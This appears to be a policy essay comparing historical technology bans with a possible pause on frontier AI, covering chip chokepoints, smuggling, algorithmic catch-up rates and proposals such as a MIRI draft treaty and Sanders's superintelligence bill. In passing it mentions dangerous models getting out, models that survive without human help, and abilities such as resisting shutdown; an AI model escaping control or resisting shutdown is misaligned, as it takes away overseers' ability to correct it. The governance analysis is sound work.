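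This theory fits the three weapons treaties in the table well. It explains less about alcohol or opium, where a government was policing its own people and had no rival's spies to fear. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, but their survey left out components such as microprocessors, and a treaty might limit those instead of the finished weapon.

Political upheaval can make inspections easier to accept. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that enemies are more willing to risk a closely monitored deal when upheaval makes them less certain that the other side will cheat. Argentina and Brazil fit this argument, since they began inspecting each other after civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries.

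### Chokepoints

A chokepoint, such as the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb, lets officials control a technology without watching everyone who might use it. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors could check a ban on producing this material more easily than a ban on making it into weapons, because the production plants are large and few, while weapons could be made at many military bases. Federal grants were a similar chokepoint for American biologists in the 1970s.

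But a chokepoint helps only if officials use it. China let the few makers of Bitcoin mining machines sell at home for almost five years after it banned mining. A chokepoint can also make force against a state more tempting, even as it makes enforcement milder for citizens. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main nuclear site, and Israel destroyed both. Nor is a chokepoint always necessary for mild enforcement, since human cloning has none that anyone controls.

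### What is cheating worth?

Profit explains why silk, drugs and Bitcoin were so hard to suppress, and why hardly anyone fought to clone people. AI Impacts has put very rough figures on the value forgone in its three case studies:

| Technology | Value forgone | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | No estimate |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion a year | 1,000–10,000 a year |
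| Deliberate infection in Covid vaccine trials | $1–10 trillion in total | 100,000–1 million in total |

AI Impacts elsewhere puts the figure for nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year, which suggests how uncertain these estimates are. It can't tell whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because much of the value would have gone to society at large.

Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrict a weapon, and many successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective. Gas is a partial exception, because most armies have given it up even though it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this partly to fear that the enemy would use gas too. Retaliation makes cheating less valuable, and it probably does more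 than any treaty to explain the long halt in nuclear testing.

A good substitute also reduces the gain from breaking a ban. The ban on lasers that permanently blind soldiers has held partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle them temporarily. The halts to supersonic airliners and CFCs fit this pattern, and so does the failure of Prohibition, since drinkers had no good substitute for alcohol. The opium campaign succeeded without a substitute, but under close supervision. Nuclear weapons are harder to explain. Most countries that could build them have refrained, perhaps because an ally's weapons protect some of them.

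### Does it help if everyone agrees that something is harmful?

Shared disapproval probably best explains the restraint on cloning. Scharre and Lamberth think that very old taboos against poison helped modern governments ban chemical and biological weapons. They also find that clear rules last better than complicated ones. Before both world wars, governments tried to limit what submarines and bombers could attack. Those limits collapsed in the fighting, but a simple rule of "no gas" mostly survived.

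The Soviet biological programme is the strongest evidence against relying on disapproval, since the government that ran it had signed the ban. Scharre and Lamberth still place the biological weapons ban among the most successful agreements, because they count a ban as successful even if some states violate it. That standard is lenient for a weapon that could start a pandemic. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, yet the states that have them keep them because they are so useful.

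Agreement can also disappear quickly in a small profession. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. By contrast, the American ban on supersonic noise lasted half a century without requiring people to agree that supersonic flight was morally wrong.

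### Do longer restraints need harsher enforcement?

Matthew Barnett's argument implies that enforcement must become harsher as evasion becomes easier. That is roughly what happened when the Ming court prescribed more executions as smuggling grew, and when American courts gave the police more freedom as people kept drinking during Prohibition. But NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA as the risks came to seem smaller, and Japan's gun control passed from foreign soldiers to ordinary police. The length of a ban is also a poor guide to its harshness, since the supersonic ban lasted four times as long as Prohibition with far milder penalties.

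Whether the restricted technology becomes more attractive during those years matters more. Scharre and Lamberth note that aircraft became more valuable in war after governments had tried to restrict bombing, while disgust at gas grew. CFCs became less valuable as old cars wore out. Encryption became cheaper and more useful, and the controls on it collapsed. None of the 24 cases clearly shows ordinary law holding for decades while the forbidden technology kept getting cheaper and more profitable. Gene editing comes closest, since CRISPR made it much easier, but the market for edited babies is still small.

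*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement between rivals lasts only while each side could still respond after discovering that the other had secretly moved ahead. When the Soviet Union broke the nuclear test pause in 1961, the United States resumed testing within two weeks and lost little. Western governments took 17 years to learn how large the Soviet germ weapons programme was, and they were lucky that it was never used against them.

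### Technologies that nobody built

Well-known cases may misrepresent how often restraint works. People remember the weapons that governments built, but an abandoned project may survive only in an archive, so historians probably undercount restraint. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has listed about 160 possible examples of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, though many still need proper investigation. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) presents the argument behind the list. The examples include a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and radioactive "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up even though a proposed treaty against it failed.

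Some of these ideas may never have been worth pursuing. Teller's bomb was far larger than any military target required. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but a more convincing explanation is that the batteries of the time stored too little energy. Counting such projects as restraint would make the record look better than it is.

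Treaties have a similar bias. Governments rarely sign agreements they don't expect to be able to check, so the hardest cases often don't appear among the failures. Surveys can also repeat one another's mistakes. Maas counts Tokugawa Japan as a successful firearms restriction of about 250 years, and so do Scharre and Lamberth, but Japanese historians had rejected that story decades earlier.

Attempts to break a rule are the most reliable evidence that people are tempted to break it. Smugglers and foam makers violated the ban on CFCs, which shows that the chemicals were still worth money, so the fall in CFC emissions is good evidence that mild enforcement can work.

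## How does frontier AI compare on those features?

A developer needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier AI model, as Peter Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026), so very few organisations can do it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China, although even the best Chinese models are some months behind. The number of possible violators in frontier AI is therefore much closer to the number of reactors in Germany than to the number of American drinkers.

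More people have the skills to improve frontier models, but probably only thousands or tens of thousands, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next-closest company would need perhaps a couple of years. Two governments could therefore start a pause, but they would soon need the others to join.

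### Models that anyone can download

Far more people can run a model than can train one, because companies publish open-weight models that are nearly as good as the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the leading open-weight models have trailed the frontier by four months on average. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. The real gap may be wider, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

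In hacking, open-weight models lag the frontier by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, but they can still do damage. Researchers gave one of them, GLM 5.3, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A pause on training could not recall open-weight models that have already been released.

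### Who makes the chips?

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips but depends on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of machines that print the finest circuits. A few other companies supply the fast memory that sits beside each processor. Few of the technologies in the table depended on such a small group of suppliers. Governments could track almost every new AI chip by monitoring a small number of factories. Peter Barnett thinks this would be considerably easier than finding the chips already sold.

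China is the country most likely to escape this chokepoint, but probably not before 2030. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of the country and limit its supply of memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. They will equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, while Nvidia's output will equal 23 million. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, it might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's computing power until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times the domestic supply of memory that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

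Governments have not always wanted to use this chokepoint. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. McGuire argues against this decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

A few countries and companies hold most of the AI chips already sold. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Older chips also quickly become a smaller share of the world's computing power, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But Scher and colleagues point out that older chips still can't be safely ignored, because a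 secret project needs a certain number of chips, however small a share of the world's total that is.

### Smuggled chips and hidden uses

Smugglers have moved many chips into China despite the export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. It combines one method based on indictments and press reports about chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers with another based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells.

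Both methods rely on guesses about undetected trade. The first assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the trade, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The known allegations alone total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that sent many of them on to China. Trade statistics also suggest that some shipments are hidden. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

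The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers. If they were gathered in one place and run at half speed, they could do 10^24 FLOP in under an hour. This is strong evidence that a country can acquire enough hidden compute to matter when its government does not object. But selling these chips is legal inside China, so the smugglers need not fear the police there. If China joined a pause, its officials would have a reason to look for the chips, as they looked for CFC-11 after 2018. China's half-enforced ban on Bitcoin mining suggests, however, that they might not look very hard.

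Officials could find large data centres fairly easily, because these need enormous buildings and power supplies. Epoch AI has estimated from abroad that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, since the same ones can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Inspectors would have to distinguish the two without learning commercial or military secrets, which is the difficulty Vaynman and Volpe found in their "dead zone".

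Peter Barnett expects governments to resist inspection most strongly at military data centres. But he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites under the START treaties, which limited their long-range weapons. If two governments did not trust any method of monitoring, they could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that they are off. They would then lose all use of the chips, including for running existing models.

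### How tempting is it to continue?

AI compares worst with the earlier cases on money. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion by August 2026. That revenue goes to a single company, though one with very large costs, whereas much of the benefit of American nuclear power would have gone to the public.

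During a pause on training, customers could keep using existing models, much as drivers kept their old air conditioners when CFC production stopped, so ordinary users would have a fairly good substitute. The leading AI companies would fare worse. Cloutier and colleagues discuss the fear that cheap open-weight models will destroy these companies' profit margins. If the leaders could not train anything better, those models might catch up within a year.

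A government that fears its rival will build superintelligence first has no such substitute. Peter Barnett warns that a war between the United States and China would make both want advanced AI even more. But the strength of the temptation depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines a country that believes the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly.

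In Carlsmith's example, if the rival races, this country has good reason to race too, because 50 is less than 60. If the rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so the country would probably do better to hold back too. Each side wants to do whatever the other does, so a pause could last with little enforcement. Matthew Barnett's tax havens, by contrast, gain from defecting whatever other countries do. Carlsmith admits that his example fails if one leader does not believe in the danger, since that leader would race anyway.

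Disapproval of AI is also weaker than disapproval of cloning. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines came to outperform people at every task. But people worry about a future version of a technology that many of them already use at work. Nobody knows exactly at what point AI would become dangerous, so campaigners have no rule as simple as "no gas".

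### How soon would a rival catch a paused leader?

These comparisons describe late 2026, and algorithmic progress will change some of them. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. If a leading developer pauses and a rival does not, the rival can eventually match it with far fewer chips. At that rate, a rival with 10 per cent of the leader's compute would catch up in about 27 months (3.3 halvings), and one with 1 per cent would take about 53 months (6.6 halvings). This assumes that the leader makes no progress and the rival gets no new chips.

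Researchers disagree widely about the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or three- to fourfold progress a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its sixtyfold figure by weighting the trends at different levels of ability, though the median of those trends is sixteenfold. Carlsmith's dates vary greatly depending on which of these rates is used.

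| Yearly fall in compute needed | Rival with 10% of the leader's compute | Rival with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 40 months | 80 months |
| 2.8-fold (halving every 8 months) | 27 months | 53 months |
| Tenfold | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fiftyfold | 7 months | 14 months |

The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely reveal how much compute they use, so researchers have to compare a few models whose test scores may not reflect how useful they are. Comparing just two models can give an implausible result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that reduction were repeated every month, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

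The faster rates may better describe how quickly a country with less compute catches up than Carlsmith's rate. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, China should lag by about 23 months. But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months, closer to what tenfold yearly progress would produce. The comparison is rough, because countries use many of their chips to run models rather than train them.

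Chinese companies can also learn from the leaders' models through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and used 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation makes it cheaper to match an existing model but does not by itself help a developer surpass it. A rival might therefore catch up with a paused leader quickly and then slow down.

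### Sixteen chips

Algorithmic progress also makes small groups of computers more capable. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to sixteen H100 chips without monitoring, and would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 5×10^14 useful FLOP a second, about half its top speed, they would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and few people would attempt that in secret.

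Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year. After three years, the same result would take 1/27 of the compute, and the sixteen chips could produce it in about 54 days. After six years, a single H100 could do it in about a month. To keep the original safety margin, officials would have to lower the limit from sixteen chips to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three.

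Models trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2025 were already somewhat behind the frontier, so a larger example gives a better idea of how long a pause at today's level might last. If training a frontier model takes 100,000 chips running for 100 days, sixteen of those chips would take about 1,700 years. With threefold yearly progress, they could do it in one year after almost seven years of pause. With tenfold progress, they could do it after a little over three.

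For the first few years, officials could enforce a pause mainly at large data centres. Later they would have to monitor consumer computers or stop people from discovering better algorithms. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try, so they would restrict research instead. This supports Matthew Barnett's argument about falling costs, but harsher enforcement could become necessary within years rather than the few decades he suggested.

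Limits on research are also harder to verify than limits on chips, because researchers do not need anything as conspicuous as a chip factory. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could deter illegal research inside its own borders, as governments already do with research on chemical and biological weapons. He thinks it would be much harder for one country to rule out a secret project in another, and that the surveillance needed to be highly confident would quickly become "extremely scary". He expects that a large group of countries could sustain a pause for at least a few years by controlling compute, but doubts they could do so for decades.

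### Would progress slow during a pause?

These calculations assume that algorithms keep improving at the old rate, which is unlikely if governments limit compute and companies stop paying for the research. Developers use large amounts of compute to test ideas, because many that work in small models fail in large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and check. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks AI can complete, and infers that if compute grew half as fast, task length would too.

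Some improvements also help only at large scale. Epoch AI discusses experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in a run thirty times as large. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the reduction would be more than 20,000-fold, though the experiments were far too small to confirm this. Much of the progress credited to new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ones at ever larger scale, and a limit on the size of training runs would cut off that source of progress.

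A limit would do less to stop people from improving their training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the measured gains. It also would not rule out a sudden discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress. A pause would probably lengthen the times in the table, but nobody has good evidence about how much, because algorithms have never developed under such a limit.

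### AI that does AI research

AI could speed up this progress even if governments stopped human researchers. As an early sign, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed a very demanding piece of code on about 2 per cent of working days in the spring of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later.

Researchers ask whether fully automated research would accelerate without limit. Suppose that doubling all the research ever done on algorithms multiplies their efficiency by 2^*r*. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then do more research. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and if it is less than 1, the process gradually slows. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI argues that many of them understate the rate of past progress, which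 makes *r* look too small, but also leave out the need for more training compute, which makes it look too large. Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in one year at about 15 per cent.

At that speed, a pause based on compute would fail almost immediately, and interviewing human researchers would not help. A company could use a model that automates research without starting a large training run, so officials would also have to monitor how people use existing models. Such models would also be tempting to build because their danger, Peter Barnett thinks, is less obvious than that of a model that can help make a weapon.

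### Losses that governments could not reverse

Peter Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily they could recover from each.

| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Yes | Chip owners defeat the monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states will not punish violators |
| With difficulty | Existing chips spread too widely; chip production becomes hard to track; developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts or war prevents cooperation |
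| Almost impossible | Algorithms improve; a new approach needs much less compute or relies on running models for longer; someone trains a dangerous model; a dangerous model gets out; a model that can survive without human help gets out |

These are his own judgements, but the pattern is convincing. Most of the reversible losses are political, and a new government could undo them. The almost irreversible ones involve knowledge or computer files, which people can copy. Training across many small sites would make enforcement especially difficult, because developers could scatter their chips as China's Bitcoin miners did. Companies and smaller groups are already publishing research on how to train this way.

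A dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists than to prevent from being trained. Training it might require 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so officials would have to watch far smaller sites. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training to spread the work across chips and save their progress. International inspectors could watch countries destroy their declared chemical weapons, but a company that deletes a model has no reliable way to prove that it kept no copy. This part of the argument is strong because it depends on how computers already work, not on a forecast.

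Peter Barnett uses "dangerous" very broadly, to cover models that could cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. Under this definition, people could reasonably disagree about whether developers have already trained a dangerous model. Barnett acknowledges that nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, or say how many untracked chips would be too many.

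He therefore advises governments to start tracking chips and testing ways to monitor them now, before they decide whether to halt anything. Halting early would avoid creating a model they could not contain, but the halt would probably have to last longer. That would leave more time for algorithms to improve and for training to move to unmonitored computers.

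## What would current proposals to slow AI enforce, and against whom?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

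Like the letter that Paul Berg's committee published in 1974, the 2023 letter relied on the goodwill of the people it addressed. But Berg's signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who could do the experiments and gave them up, while few of the 2023 signatories controlled a large training run. The 2023 letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop, but no government did.

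### Pledges and the White House accord

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to stop training stronger models if it could not keep their risks within limits it had set. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses. Nobody outside the company could penalise it for that, because Anthropic had written the policy itself and was free to change it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued that one company's restraint is not enough, because a single careless company could endanger everybody even if most were careful (summarised in Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Anthropic still takes smaller steps alone. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that would improve later models, and it postponed its next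 training run from November 2026 to January 2027 to work on security and safety. Amodei also writes in the essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

President Nixon unilaterally ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, and the halt lasted even though the Soviet Union soon expanded its own programme. Nixon could take this risk because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An AI company that stops while its rivals continue has no comparable protection and may lose its customers within months.

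On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that breaks these commitments risks embarrassment and the president's disapproval.

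The accord most resembles the arrangement of the late 1970s, when private companies reportedly followed the NIH rules on recombinant DNA while Congress debated whether to make those rules law. But the NIH rules specified which experiments scientists should put off, while the accord lets companies train whatever they like.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further by passing laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect at the start of 2027. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure. Only a handful of companies are that large, and university researchers and start-ups are required to report little.

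These companies must report serious incidents and publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit dangerous abilities. California normally allows 15 days to report an incident, and New York allows 72 hours. California also protects employees who report dangers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

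The fines are small for such rich companies. California can impose up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones. In August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity and lawsuits probably worry the companies more than the fines do.

None of these laws halts AI development. California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, so a pause promised in that framework would have some legal force, but the company may change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

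Chemical companies have similar reporting duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but inspectors visit their plants and check the records against what they find. State officials will mostly have to trust what AI companies tell them, at least until the Illinois audits begin.

Congress could also override state AI laws. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). California's moratorium on nuclear plants survived in court because federal law still let states reject plants for economic reasons. A state that wanted to halt AI might look for similar grounds, but Congress could rule them out by writing a broader law.

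### Inspectors inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter would not restrict anyone. Its signatories know their technology as well as Berg's signatories knew theirs, but most of them can't stop a project by refusing to work on it, because their employers could assign somebody else.

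Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He set out possible legislation in November, with five elements. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The law would also prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement and moderate the speed of progress across the industry.

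The government could block a model's training as well as its release. Stanton quotes Amodei's condition that officials follow a well-defined procedure, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". One way to slow self-improvement would be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successor. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days, several times Anthropic's own wait.

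The United States regulates nuclear power in much the same way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence, and Scher and colleagues note that it keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial plant. Meat companies can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. Neither system requires officials to watch the public, and a company can take the regulator to court.

An evaluator at an AI company would have a harder job than a reactor inspector. Engineers know what temperature and pressure a reactor should have, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Breaches of the waiting period would also be hard to detect from outside, since a company could quietly let a new model suggest improvements to the next one. When Ullrich and Seeburg used an uncertified carrier molecule in 1977, the public learned of it months later from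 a reporter. Evaluators with access to a company's records would have a better chance of noticing a similar breach.

Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would combine the domestic rules with tighter controls on exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and would stop Chinese companies from renting American data centres. His plan therefore depends on the American lead. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so a wait of two or three months for each major new model could use up much of that lead unless the export controls slowed China too.

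*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to legislate, but one professor of public affairs told Stanton that he expected Trump to veto anything they passed.

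### Two bills from Bernie Sanders

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two much stronger halts. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. It would be the easiest halt to enforce, because nobody can build a large data centre unnoticed. California's moratorium on new nuclear plants likewise made construction wait for a federal decision. But an unbuilt reactor produces no electricity, while AI companies could continue to train better models in the data centres they already have.

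In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary published by Sanders's office, defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system that met either definition would be illegal. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the American government.

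The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their existence. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it.

The first definition is broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because it includes systems that only match human ability. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported it more narrowly, as covering AI that exceeds human ability. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban.

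This objection to the definition is serious. Current models already match or beat people at many tasks, and a developer could not easily tell in advance whether a prosecutor would call that range "broad". Carol Bond's case showed how far prosecutors can stretch a broad definition. The objection is weaker as a claim that companies would become criminals overnight, because the agency is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Congress could largely answer the objection by defining the range of tasks and giving owners of existing models time to comply.

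The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects for a different reason. It argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, so banning it would be a profound mistake (ITIF 2026). A permanent ban would give up any of these benefits that depend on superintelligence. Some people in the industry think the risk is worse than that loss. Cappelletti quotes OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who support the bill, but also reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

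The pause in the bill most resembles Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, which stopped a few large companies at once while politicians decided what to do next. Both had powerful opponents, and both could lead to a permanent ban. But Germany lost nothing when France kept its reactors running, while an American pause would let Chinese developers catch up. For that reason, the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect with or without them.

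### The terms of the MIRI draft treaty

The most detailed plan for an international halt is the draft treaty by Scher, Barnett and colleagues. They describe the numbers in its fifteen articles as guesses that governments would have to revise. The halt would last until researchers could show that superintelligence was safe, which might take decades.

Anyone could run a training job of less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Sixteen H100 chips could do that much in about a week. At the same speed, they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about four years with more precise arithmetic. For training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit all its training code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be in the building and give written approval before training began.

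Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. California's law begins to apply at 100 times that amount. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s and place it in a declared site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them over a network if they had to be moved. Each country would list its chips by location and serial number and update the list every 90 days. Moving any of these chips would require 14 days' notice and permission from an international technical body, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would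 also monitor chip factories and track each new chip until it was installed.

At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun some of the work to check that the operators had described it truthfully. Inspectors might also insist on slow connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would make large training runs impractical while still letting customers use existing models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with reliable built-in monitoring are two to five years away, so people would have to guard the sites until then.

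Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but that groups of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. To find the smaller groups, national authorities would study sales records, question technicians who build data centres, and have police pursue smugglers. Officers might then search the server rooms of a few universities and small companies. Ordinary households would be largely unaffected, since very few people own chips in these quantities.

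### Researchers under the draft treaty

The heaviest domestic restrictions would fall on researchers, because better algorithms could otherwise undermine the limits on chips. The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose models much stronger or cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for training models across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would classify each topic as controlled, meaning they monitor it, or prohibited. Member states would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

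American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on these subjects or now worked on related ones, and each person's own government could have someone present. Officials would also track where these people worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the relevant hardware companies employ roughly a million. The number of people interviewed would depend greatly on what officials counted as related work.

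Each country would set its own penalties. A footnote raises the idea of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. People who reported violations would be protected from retaliation, and other member countries would offer asylum to them and their families.

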